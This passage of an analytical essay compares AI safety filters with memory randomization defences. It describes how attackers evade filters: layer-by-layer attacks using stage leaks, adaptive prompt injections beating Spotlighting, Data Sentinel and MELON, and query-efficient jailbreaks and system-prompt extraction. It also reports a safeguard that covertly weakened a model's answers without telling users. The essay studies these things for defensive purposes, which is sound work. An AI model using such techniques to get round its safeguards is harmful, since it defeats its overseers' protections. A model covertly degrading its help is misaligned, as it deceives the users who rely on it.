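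Rudd and colleagues built two such attacks on nginx and one on the Apache web server, and all three took control with Readactor's full protection switched on. The method limits an attacker to functions for which the program holds a pointer, but these were enough to start other programs on the server. Encrypting the pointers doesn't prevent the attack either, because an attacker can copy an encrypted pointer without decrypting it. Rudd and colleagues note that the ASLR-Guard paper mentions this possibility.

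This result matters more than another leak would, because engineers can respond to a leak by repairing the flaw, randomizing the layout again or shuffling the code more finely. None of those steps would have stopped these attacks, which did not leak the addresses. A program must keep its pointers in a form it can use, and an attacker who controls enough of its memory can use them too, so hiding the addresses completely can still fail to protect the program.

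Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023), in *R2C*, dispute how general this conclusion is. To recognize a useful pointer, the attacker has to know how the program arranges its data. R2C randomizes the layout of the data as well as the code and adds booby-trapped pointers, which together slow programs by 6.6 to 8.5%. They conclude that the attack shows a dead end for defences that randomize only code, but no fundamental limit on randomization. Rudd and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They expected that an attacker who can still read the rearranged data could, at least in theory, learn the new arrangement too. R2C shows that their attacks depended on the data layout as well as the hidden pointers, but defenders must then keep that layout secret too.

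Rudd and colleagues preferred checking pointers to adding more randomization. In *Hide and Seek*, another version of their study, Rudd, Hobson and colleagues added such a check to Readactor. The program uses a secret key to compute a code for each function pointer from the pointer and the address where it is stored. If an attacker copies the pointer to another address, the code no longer matches and the program does not use it. The check raised Readactor's slowdown from 6.4% to 9.7%. It leaves one gap, because an attacker can still put back a pointer that was stored earlier at the same address.

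### Checks that depend on a key

Pointer authentication builds a similar check into the processor. The chip designer Arm introduced it in 2017, and Apple's chips have included it since 2018. The processor computes a short code

code = *F*(key, pointer, salt),

where *F* is a cryptographic function and the salt is an extra value that the program supplies. A 64-bit pointer has some unused bits at the top, and the code goes there. Before the program uses the pointer, the processor computes the code again and compares the two. If they differ, the program crashes.

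An attacker who can read every pointer and its code, and who knows the whole design, still needs the key to compute a valid code for a different address. The key is also much harder to recover than a random offset or PointGuard's mask, because the outputs of a good cryptographic function don't reveal its key.

The processor holds the key in a privileged register that ordinary programs cannot read, according to *PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022). Apple's systems use five secret 128-bit values, according to its *Operating system integrity*. For return addresses and many other pointers, the salt includes where the pointer is stored, which blocks the kind of copying that Rudd and colleagues demonstrated. But Apple's list gives ordinary function pointers a salt of zero, so their authentication code does not depend on where they are stored. The check alone would not stop an attacker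 from replacing one validly signed function pointer with another.

Ravichandran and colleagues defeated pointer authentication on Apple's M1 chip without learning the key. The authentication codes are only 11 to 31 bits long, depending on the system. That is normally enough, because a wrong guess crashes the program, which then restarts with new keys. But modern processors save time by executing some instructions before knowing whether they are needed, then discarding the results if they are not. A wrong guess in this discarded work doesn't cause a crash, and small timing differences show whether the guess was right. The slides for *PACMAN* give 2.69 milliseconds per guess, so trying every 16-bit code takes less than three minutes.

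An attacker needs an existing memory flaw to make use of a valid code, and the researchers added one to the operating system for their demonstration. MIT CSAIL's *PACMAN Attacking ARM Pointer Authentication with Speculative Execution* (2022) reports no known real-world use, but it also says that the attack leaves no logs and that Arm later found nine of its own processor designs vulnerable. Ravichandran and colleagues draw a wider lesson about what they call "security-by-crash". A short code is safe only if wrong guesses cause crashes, and the processor let attackers guess without causing any. The designers of code-pointer integrity had made a similar assumption about their hidden region.

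Memory tagging, which Arm specified in 2019, gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a pointer to the block has to carry the same tag. The hardware compares the two tags when the program uses the pointer. If a buffer overflow runs into the next block, the tags do not match and the program crashes. The overflow fails even if the attacker knows every address in memory, but an attacker who learns the right tags may get past the check.

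Apple therefore put much of its effort into keeping the tags secret. In 2025 it introduced a system based on an improved form of tagging, described in Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that Apple's first version of pointer authentication exposed timing differences that could reveal a valid code, and cites research showing that tags on Google's Pixel phones leaked in a similar way. Apple designed its new chips so that a tag's value cannot affect the work a processor does ahead of time. The system often renews the starting value of the random tag generator, which makes future tags hard to predict. A separate monitor guards the memory that holds the tags, even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. Apple also limited another kind of leak, from work the processor discards, so that attackers would typically need at least 25 suitable stretches of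 code to make an attack reliable.

Apple's design is close to what Kerckhoffs asked for, because Apple explains it publicly and relies on the secrecy of tags that the system can change. Apple reports that its own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the earlier real-world attacks it tried. But in May 2026, the security firm Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel to succeed with the new protection on. Its researchers found the flaws on 25 April with help from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and had a working attack by 1 May. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) reported in July that Apple had fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6.

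Calif said its attack succeeded because it had the right flaws to exploit. It described the attack as "data-only", meaning that it altered a program's data without redirecting its code. A tag check can stop only errors that cross from one tag to another. Apple had already said that an overflow within a single block could pass the check, although it considered such flaws extremely rare.

### Barriers and hiding places

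If someone published a complete map of a program's memory, pointer authentication would still reject a forged pointer, and the hardware version of code-pointer integrity would still keep other instructions out of the safe region. The versions that rely on hiding the region would fail at once, because only its secret location protected it.

Barriers also have weaknesses. They can slow a program considerably, they stop only the actions they check, and some depend on keys or tags that an attacker may be able to guess or read through a side channel. Apple needed both new hardware and operating system changes to protect its tags.

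The second premise should therefore be narrower. Deeper hiding can help a lot when each guess carries a penalty for the attacker and someone is watching, judging by the gap between 16 and 51,000 expected crashes. It helps much less when attackers can test guesses unnoticed, and it may not help at all when they can use what is hidden without finding it.

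## What is secret in a safety filter

The argument's third premise is that a secret filter protects a model the way a random address protects a program. If so, some part of the filter must serve the same function as the random offset. Developers keep several parts of their filters private, but a private part counts as a key only if it is random, short, independent of what the filter does, not revealed when the filter is used, and easy to replace.

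Researchers who test machine-learning defences use a similar standard. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, tell designers not to count on hiding a defence's algorithm. They accept a small secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak, and if queries reveal nothing about it. Their example of a bad secret is a classifier that adds the same random vector *v* to every output:

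observed output = expected output + *v*.

Anyone who can predict the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to find *v*. An attacker locates a randomized library by the same kind of subtraction, so a random number inside a filter is not automatically a good key.

### What developers have published

Anthropic has described the design of its filters in two papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and forbidden content. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests covering all the categories, then harmless and harmful answers to them. Anthropic expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples,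 adding known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and having a model invent new attacks. It then adds a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms and trains one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

The output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and updates this score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the score rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer. The paper gives the formula that training minimizes, names the Claude models that Anthropic turned into classifiers, and refers readers to an appendix for the full constitutions. According to a footnote, the paper omits certain details "to preserve system security".

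The 2026 paper, which introduced the cheap first stage that reads the model's activations, is more specific. Cunningham and colleagues report that the second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and that it read about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores of the two stages:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(first stage) + 0.45 × *z*(second stage).

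They also explain that they set the threshold for several versions so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI publishes less, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model it released in September, also describes two stages. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and pass anything relevant to a second model that reasons about how dangerous the answer is. For higher-risk uses, a classifier that reads the model's activations can pause an answer while another check runs. OpenAI added these activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The system card names some of the help that the filters restrict, but users cannot see the internal policies. OpenAI calls this part of the card a public summary of an internal report that also contains details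 attackers could use.

Google DeepMind says it publishes evaluation results and plans for reducing risks in safety reports, and summarizes them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists "mitigation approaches" among the essential information such cards should provide. Google also offers a filter called Model Armor. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested it and three other filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They could describe how the other three work, but Model Armor is proprietary.

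*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences for image classifiers, proposes that designers assume attackers at least know the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Anthropic's two papers supply much of that knowledge, and anyone with an account can query its products. The remaining secrets are mainly the weights (the numbers that a classifier learns in training), the individual training examples and the exact threshold.

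### Comparing the parts with a key

The table applies two of the tests for a key, randomness and cheap replacement, to each part of Anthropic's filter.

| Part | What Anthropic has published | Random? | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An outline, with the models it started from | No | New research and testing |
| Order of stages | The full order | No | Little work, but much higher running costs |
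| Written policy | Example categories and constitutions | No | New rules, new data and retraining |
| Training data | How it makes the data | Partly | New examples and retraining |
| Weights | Nothing | Partly | Retraining and checking |
| Threshold | The target refusal rate for some versions | No | Changing one number |

The order of the stages would be a poor secret even if Anthropic had not published it. Two stages have only two possible orders, which is one bit of uncertainty, and one order is far more likely because it takes less compute. If the classifier that needs more compute came first, it would have to process all the traffic instead of 5.5%, or about 18 times as much.

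The threshold is the part of the filter most like a key, in that developers can easily change it. But they choose it to balance false alarms against missed dangers. If Anthropic drew it at random every day, the filter would let dangerous answers through more often on some days and block harmless ones more often on others.

A policy is hard to keep secret because its content follows from its purpose. Someone who knows which steps make a chemical weapon difficult to build can guess much of what the rules forbid. People can also infer the policy from what the filter blocks, since the filter is meant to block what the policy forbids. How the rules treat borderline cases is harder to guess and may be worth hiding. OpenAI gives its internal testers its safeguard policies and says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find.

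A language model generates the training data partly at random, so a second run would produce different examples. But both sets would illustrate the same rules, so a classifier trained on the second set should learn to block much the same things.

Weights are much longer than a key. The activation-reading first stage is the simplest classifier in the system, with one weight for each activation it reads. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, to take an example from Cunningham and colleagues, that makes

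46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights,

or about three million bits if each weight takes up 16. The secret values in Apple's pointer authentication have 128 bits each.

A developer could still guard a file of that size, but weights have a more basic problem as a key. A program does the same thing wherever the operating system loads it, so the system can pick any offset. A filter's weights determine what it blocks. Write *f*(*w*, *x*) for the decision that a filter with weights *w* makes about a text *x*, and suppose that a developer replaces *w* with new weights *w*′. If

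*f*(*w*′, *x*) = *f*(*w*, *x*) for every text *x*,

then everything that got past the old filter also gets past the new one, and the change has achieved nothing. If the two filters disagree about some texts, the developer has changed what the filter blocks. That does no harm only if the old filter was wrong about those texts. New weights can therefore do the work of a new key only if they change the filter's mistakes and leave its correct decisions alone.

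The third premise is therefore mostly wrong about filters like Anthropic's. Their weights and policies are part of the design, so keeping them private means keeping the design secret, whereas address-space randomization depends on a secret key.

### A filter's random seed

Some of the differences between two sets of weights come from chance. Training begins with a random seed, a number that determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two filters trained from different seeds can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The seed is short, random and unrelated to the policy, so it has most of the properties of a key. Keeping it secret helps hide which dangerous texts the filter wrongly accepts.

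A new seed gives more protection when the new filter shares fewer of the old filter's mistakes. Suppose each filter lets through one attack in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, an attack that worked on the old filter has only a 0.1% chance of working on the new one, and the attacker has to start again. If the filters share half their mistakes, half of the attacker's working attacks still succeed after the change.

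Results from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the overlap is large. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests with three classifiers trained on the same examples. Two were language models of different sizes that read the text, and the third read the main model's activations. The two text readers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the activation reader's scores did with the larger text reader's. Averaging the scores of the two text readers improved the filter only modestly, while averaging those of the activation reader and the larger text reader helped much more.

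Two filters that differ only in their seed would have even more in common than the two text readers, which started from different models. The filters' mistakes would therefore probably overlap at least as much, although the comparison did not include such a pair. If so, a developer who wants a filter that makes different mistakes would do better to change the type of classifier than the seed. OpenAI uses a similar idea for dangerous biology requests. It trains its model's refusals separately from its filters, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

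A new seed is also expensive compared with a new offset, because the developer has to train and check the classifier again.

### Classifiers built with a secret key

Several research groups tried to give classifiers a real key. Most were defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) explicitly bases its defence on Kerckhoffs's principle. It assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and sees the classifier's outputs, but cannot access a block inside the classifier that uses a secret key. In experiments, the defence held up against the best-known attacks of the time.

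*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that uses a secret key to transform each image before it reaches the classifier. The classifier must be trained on images transformed with the same key, so changing the key means retraining it. The paper also assumes that attackers cannot see the model's outputs with the correct key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) argues that such defences make attacks ineffective as long as the key stays secret. But a public chatbot cannot hide its filter's decisions from users, so it could not meet the 2020 paper's condition.

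*Sitatapatra* (2019) has a more modest goal. It puts different keys in different copies of a classifier so that an attack developed on one copy does not work on the others. The paper concedes that someone who can use a protected copy can still learn to attack it by watching its inputs and outputs. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) uses a key to choose how a detector monitors a classifier's activations. The paper suggests that a company could sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, so that attacks on the first would not work on the second.

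These keys protect copies that the attacker cannot query. Layout randomization similarly stops an attacker from using their own copy of a program to look up an address in someone else's. But if a company runs one filter for all its users, attackers can query the same copy they want to defeat. The company could give groups of customers filters with different keys, but it would have to train and check each filter, and an attacker might be able to open an account in any group.

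### Classifiers that behave randomly

A filter can also make new random choices each time it runs. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposed this for spam filters and intrusion detectors, where attackers try to guess which features the classifier looks for. Yang found that adding randomness both when training a classifier and when using it made a standard method more robust. Carlini and colleagues count this kind of randomness as an acceptable secret, because an attacker can know the range of possible choices without knowing which one the system will make next.

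Such randomness can help someone who keeps trying. If a filter catches a certain dangerous text with probability *p* each time, and its random choices are independent, it catches the text on all of *N* attempts with probability

*p*ᴺ.

If a randomized filter has a probability *p* = 0.99 of blocking a text on each independent attempt, the chance that it blocks all *N* = 100 attempts is about 37%, so the text has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A filter without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resending a blocked text doesn't help.

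In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on an image-classifier defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise patterns every time. The random version did worse against repeated attacks, even with 100 copies per vote, the number its designers had used.

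Lucas and colleagues then tested three randomized defences against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Two worked about as well without the randomness. Under attack, the third classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it matched its result with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection came from other steps in the defences, so fresh randomness protected these systems very little even though it passes the tests for a key.

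Chatbot users, by contrast, see only a filter's replies. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomness did make classifiers more robust to attackers who could only send queries. For a safety filter, then, randomness makes each reply less informative but also gives a blocked text another chance to pass if it is resubmitted. Retrying helps less when an attacker needs more than one answer. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, someone who needs eight answers would have to make about 800 attempts on average, which gives the developer more opportunities to notice.

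### A published filter with a private policy

A developer can publish a filter's weights and keep only its policy secret. Companies that offer closed models usually include filters, but people who build on open models often have to add their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that these developers need more filtering tools. Open tools also let them keep control of their safeguards when a supplier changes its models.

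OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. The developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about the policy and labels the text. A new policy takes effect immediately, without retraining. Being easy to change is an important property of a key, and the policy in Anthropic's filters lacks it.

The policy still isn't random, and a long document may contain very little that outsiders cannot guess. Suppose someone who knows the subject can predict the whole policy except for ten borderline topics, each equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. The secret then amounts to ten bits, and ten clear test questions would reveal it. The developer could then change the rules on those topics, but that would also change what legitimate users can do, whereas address-space randomization can draw a new offset without affecting the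 program's users.

Publishing the model also lets attackers practise on their own computers, where the developer cannot see them. They can give it a guessed policy and see which texts it accepts. OpenAI describes the second stage of its own filter as specially trained and "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", so the public model may only approximate it.

### Random markers and hidden tests

Some secrets in AI defences are real keys. An assistant that reads web pages for its user may encounter a prompt injection, which is text written to make the assistant follow someone else's instructions. To keep the page separate from the user's request, the system could put a random 64-bit marker before and after it, and draw a new marker for every session. The author of the page would have to guess the right one of 2⁶⁴ values to fake the closing marker. The marker is short, random, easy to replace and unrelated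 to what the filter blocks, and it stays secret as long as the assistant never repeats it.

This key protects only the boundary between the page and the request. In memory tagging, the processor stops the program if it finds the wrong tag, but a language model reads the markers as more text and may still follow instructions between them.

Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called Spotlighting, which marks text with special delimiters and tells the model which parts to trust. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a public competition found another 265 successful attacks. The researchers saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without such defences. This suggests that few of the attacks relied on faking a delimiter, so making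 the delimiters unpredictable would probably have stopped few of them.

Nasr and colleagues also tested two defences that hide a test from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text being checked, and flags the text if the model fails. Its designers had reported almost no missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Data Sentinel accepts a text only when the model repeats the word correctly, so the attacks succeeded while the secret was working as intended. The attacks on Readactor similarly succeeded by reusing hidden pointers without learning any addresses.

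The other defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to instructions in the outside text. The substitute request is part of the design rather than a key, so the experiment roughly measures the benefit of keeping a design secret. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when designed without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when designed with full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore had a real benefit, raising the attacks' failure rate from 5% to 24%, but most attacks still succeeded.

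## What a filter's replies reveal

The argument's fourth premise is that a filter's replies give users what they need to defeat it. Whether that is true depends partly on how much the replies reveal. Information theory gives an exact answer for a random address and a rougher one for a filter.

### Counting the bits in a reply

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an unknown value, measured in bits. A secret with *K* equally likely values has log₂ *K* bits of entropy, so the 65,536 possible library offsets in PaX, the Linux extension from the 2004 experiment, have 16 bits. If some values are more likely than others, the entropy is lower.

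Mutual information measures how much a reply reveals about a secret. It equals the secret's entropy before the reply minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. A reply that the attacker could have predicted reveals nothing.

Suppose an attacker guesses a whole 16-bit offset and can see whether the guess was right. A right guess would reveal all 16 bits, but it has only one chance in 65,536. A wrong guess rules out a single offset, which is worth about 0.00002 bits. On average the reply reveals

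(1/65,536) × 16 + (65,535/65,536) × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0003 bits.

If the server's behaviour confirms a single byte, a guess at that byte has one chance in 256 of being right. The server's response then reveals about 0.037 bits on average, nearly 140 times as much as its response to a guess with one chance in 65,536.

Fano's inequality, a theorem from the 1950s, converts these amounts into a minimum number of queries. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for *K* equally likely secrets. With entropy measured in bits, it is

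probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (information revealed + 1) / log₂ *K*.

In other words, an attacker who wants to be right nearly every time has to collect nearly as much information as there was uncertainty to begin with. If each of *N* replies reveals at most *I* bits, the attacker collects at most *N* × *I* bits. An attacker who accepts a probability of error of at most *ε* therefore needs

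*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I* queries.

For the 16-bit offset and a 10% chance of error, that comes to (0.9 × 16 − 1) / 0.000266, or about 50,000 queries. Trying one offset after another gives a 90% chance of success after about 59,000 tries, so no cleverer order of guessing could save much.

Scarlett and Cevher distinguish attackers who fix all their queries in advance from adaptive ones, who choose each query after seeing the earlier replies. Adapting hardly helps an attacker who must guess the whole offset at once, because every wrong guess gets the same reply. It helps a great deal in attacks like those of Bittau and colleagues, where the server's replies let the attacker confirm one byte at a time. Feedback on partial success therefore matters more than the size of the secret. With it, an eight-byte secret takes about 1,030 tries on average, compared with 32,768 for a two-byte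 secret that the attacker can only guess whole.

Most users learn far less than one bit from each reply because they expect their harmless requests to pass, and nearly all do. An adaptive user can learn more by choosing borderline requests, whose outcomes are harder to predict. But the bound on how many replies a user needs applies only to identifying the secret completely, and getting past a filter may not require that.

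### An attempt to measure leaks from language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to apply this kind of calculation to attacks on language models. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Each attack aimed to make the model reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives it), to jailbreak the model, or to recover text that researchers had trained it to forget.

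Kaneko and Baldwin also varied what the attacker could see. Some attackers saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it gave to each token, or both. The differences were large:

| What the attacker saw | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| Answers only | A thousand |
| Answers and token probabilities | A hundred |
| Answers and full reasoning | A few dozen |

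The researchers judged success automatically. A recovered system prompt or forgotten text counted if it scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely two texts match. A jailbreak counted if OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, flagged the answer in any category. That is a fairly low standard, because a flagged answer may still be wrong or useless to someone who wants to do harm. The researchers stopped each attack after 2,000 queries, so the experiment could not measure how many more queries the hardest cases would need.

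For each setting, the researchers estimated how many bits a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, and compared this with the number of queries the attack needed. For adaptive attacks the two were inversely related, so twice as many bits went with about half as many queries. On a graph with logarithmic scales, an exact inverse relation has a slope of −1, and the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that used a fixed method of rewording showed no such pattern, because they didn't use the replies and so gained little from what the replies revealed. Their slopes lay between −0.32 and 0.26, and they needed far more queries.

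The theory behind the experiment has a mistake in it. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts an error rate of *ε* always needs at least

log₂(1/*ε*) / *I* queries.

Suppose the secret is whether a fair coin landed heads, and the reply gives the answer. The reply reveals one bit, so *I* = 1. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, which rounds up to seven queries, but the attacker knows the answer after one.

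The mistake is near the end of the proof. By Fano's inequality, the attacker must collect at least the secret's original entropy minus the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. Kaneko and Baldwin replace that difference with log₂(1/*ε*), which can be much larger than the original entropy. For example, a yes-or-no secret has at most one bit of entropy, however small the permitted error *ε* is.

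Kaneko and Baldwin also give the standard bound for secrets with many possible values. When there are enough values, their own formula follows from that bound, so it is true but weaker. For the 16-bit offset and a 10% error rate, the standard bound gives a minimum of 13.4/*I* queries, while their formula gives only 3.3/*I*. The mistake matters most for jailbreaks, because they treat the result of a jailbreak as a yes-or-no property. They report that none of their adaptive attacks needed fewer queries than the formula's minimum, but that shows only how those attacks performed.

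Their measure also has limited relevance to secret filters, because it concerns whether an attack succeeds, not how a filter works. A user who receives a complete answer to a forbidden question can see that the attack succeeded without learning why the filter missed it. A user who receives an error message naming the rule behind a block learns something about the filter, but already knew that the attempt had failed. The experiment also did not test a separate safety filter like Anthropic's.

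The query counts don't depend on the faulty proof, however. They support the conclusion that showing token probabilities or full reasoning can cut the number of queries an adaptive attack needs by a factor of ten or more. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that making the models' answers less random increased the number of queries attacks took. A developer who wants to slow attackers down therefore has reason to hide the probabilities and the raw reasoning, even without a trustworthy formula for how many more queries attackers will then need.

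### What deployed filters show their users

Blocking a request reveals that the filter judged it dangerous, and the reply often reveals more. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, describes a response that includes the policy category and a sentence of explanation. The filter can also stop the model partway through an answer, so the user may see where it stopped. If the classifier updates its score after every token, the stopping point roughly indicates which passage pushed the score over the threshold.

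The format of the reply also shows what kind of check produced it. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's API, the response contains a special stop code. Input that fails a validation check produces an error, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic tells programmers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. A single block is therefore fairly reliable evidence of how the filter will respond to that text.

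An attacker who learns which stage blocked a request knows how far the attack got, much like one who learns from a server's response that one byte of a guessed address is correct. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) studied this with a test system that had an input filter, a model and an output filter. They report that the API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that users could infer the same about OpenAI's GPT-5 from side channels over a series of queries.

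In their experiments, an attack that used this information succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests. Existing attacks that did not target the layers separately succeeded on 0%. When the researchers developed an attack on a substitute system and then applied it to the target, without learning which stage had blocked a request, it succeeded 33% of the time. The gap between 71% and 33% does not measure the value of the stage information alone, because the transferred attack also had to work on a system it was not developed on. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, the researchers' plain-language summary, still calls the information critical to the attack's effectiveness. The researchers also caution that their filters were probably much smaller than commercial ones and did not use the extensive training data behind Anthropic's.

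A numerical score would reveal more than a block does. With a scale of 1,000 steps, one reply could contain up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, compared with at most one bit for a block. More importantly, the score would show a user whether a change of wording had made a request look more or less dangerous, even if the filter still blocked it. The response in Anthropic's guide has a category and an explanation, but no score.

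The timing of a refusal can reveal which stage produced it, even when the text does not. If a system stops as soon as one stage flags a request, a refusal from an early stage arrives sooner than one from a later stage. McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every request through all the stages, even after one flags it. They also recommend making all refusals look similar, whether they come from a classifier or from the model. One way is to have the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks something.

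Running the remaining stages on blocked requests takes little extra compute if the filter blocks few of them. It is harder to hide that a request was allowed only after a closer check. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the compute-intensive second stage ran on about 5.5% of traffic during a trial. If that stage adds a measurable delay, a user could learn that the first stage flagged a request that was later allowed. Anthropic could hide this by running the second stage on every request, which would take about 18 times as much second-stage compute, or by delaying every reply by the same amount.

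Identical refusals would also make things harder for honest users. Anthropic advises programmers to detect classifier blocks and automatically send the request to another model, which requires a reply that their software can recognize. The category helps someone whose harmless request was blocked see how the filter misclassified it. Anthropic's current guide still includes the different formats, so the company has evidently not adopted the advice to make every refusal look alike.

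Even if developers follow all of this advice, users can still tell a refusal from an answer. To withhold this last piece of information, developers have to keep users from noticing that the filter has acted.

### Filters that act without telling the user

Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with a safeguard that secretly weakened Fable 5's help with training frontier language models. The launch announcement listed the safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and against distillation, all of which notified users when they acted. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards* notes, the silent one appeared only in the system card, a technical document about the model. According to the card's original wording, preserved in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard could change the user's prompt, alter the model's activations or make small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic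 expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the secrecy. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. Users who run into a visible filter can keep rewording a request until it passes, so the filter has to cover a wide area around the content that the developer wants to block. Users who don't know that they have been blocked have less reason to try again, so a silent filter can have a narrower target. This let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

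A silent filter's decisions stay hidden only as long as users cannot recognize a weakened answer. Users who test the answer, for example by running the code or giving the same task to another model, may notice that something is wrong. Large AI developers were the safeguard's main target, and they are unusually well equipped to run such tests. A student or a small company is much more likely to accept the weakened answer as the best the model can do. The secrecy may therefore be more effective at deceiving honest users flagged by mistake than the developers it is meant to deceive.

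Users whose requests are flagged by mistake lose some time if the filter is visible, but they can rephrase the request, complain or use another model. If the filter is silent, they may spend days building on bad advice. They also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one of the main ways to find out how often the filter is wrong. Although the safeguard affected only three requests in 10,000, anyone who got a disappointing answer about AI development could wonder whether the safeguard was the cause.

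*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics raised several of these concerns within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose, in an underhand way, access to leading models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic maintained that its classifiers narrowly targeted areas such as the infrastructure for training large models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. While the safeguard acted without telling users, a cancer researcher had no direct way to check whether Neyshabur or Anthropic was right.

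The safeguard also conflicted with Anthropic's own standards for the model. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to make clear any way in which it is failing to help. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the safeguard steered the model to do the opposite, even though Anthropic had not changed that training goal.

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it called the silent version "the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard as working like the model's other new filters, which notify users when triggered. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic thus accepted that it might interrupt a larger number of honest users so that it could tell them when it did.

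OpenAI also sends some flagged requests to a weaker model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a programmer's blog post from April, reports that when OpenAI's coding tool Codex detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, it passed the request to the older model GPT-5.2. The user saw a notice, and the model's name appeared in the logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a February post on the forum Hacker News, a user complained that Codex had made this switch without notice. The user became suspicious because the tool was slower and its answers felt different, and then found the older model's name in the logs. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a user can discover an unannounced change.

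OpenAI now runs additional checks on accounts whose recent activity meets its safety criteria, and may offer to retry a request with a faster but less capable model. It promises on its help page that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but the promise covers only that control. Anthropic's short-lived safeguard remains the clearest confirmed case of a silent filter in 2026, and it became public because Anthropic described it in the system card. Forethought warns that other invisible interventions are entirely feasible, and users would struggle to detect one that a developer didn't disclose.

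## Whether an attacker needs the filter's secret

To take over a randomized program, an attacker has to learn an address or, as in the attacks on Readactor, reuse a hidden pointer without learning where it points. An attacker can defeat a filter just by finding a dangerous request that it wrongly accepts, which security researchers call evasion. Extraction is harder, because the attacker has to learn how the filter decides well enough to copy it. Someone can evade a filter through luck or persistence without learning why a certain wording worked.

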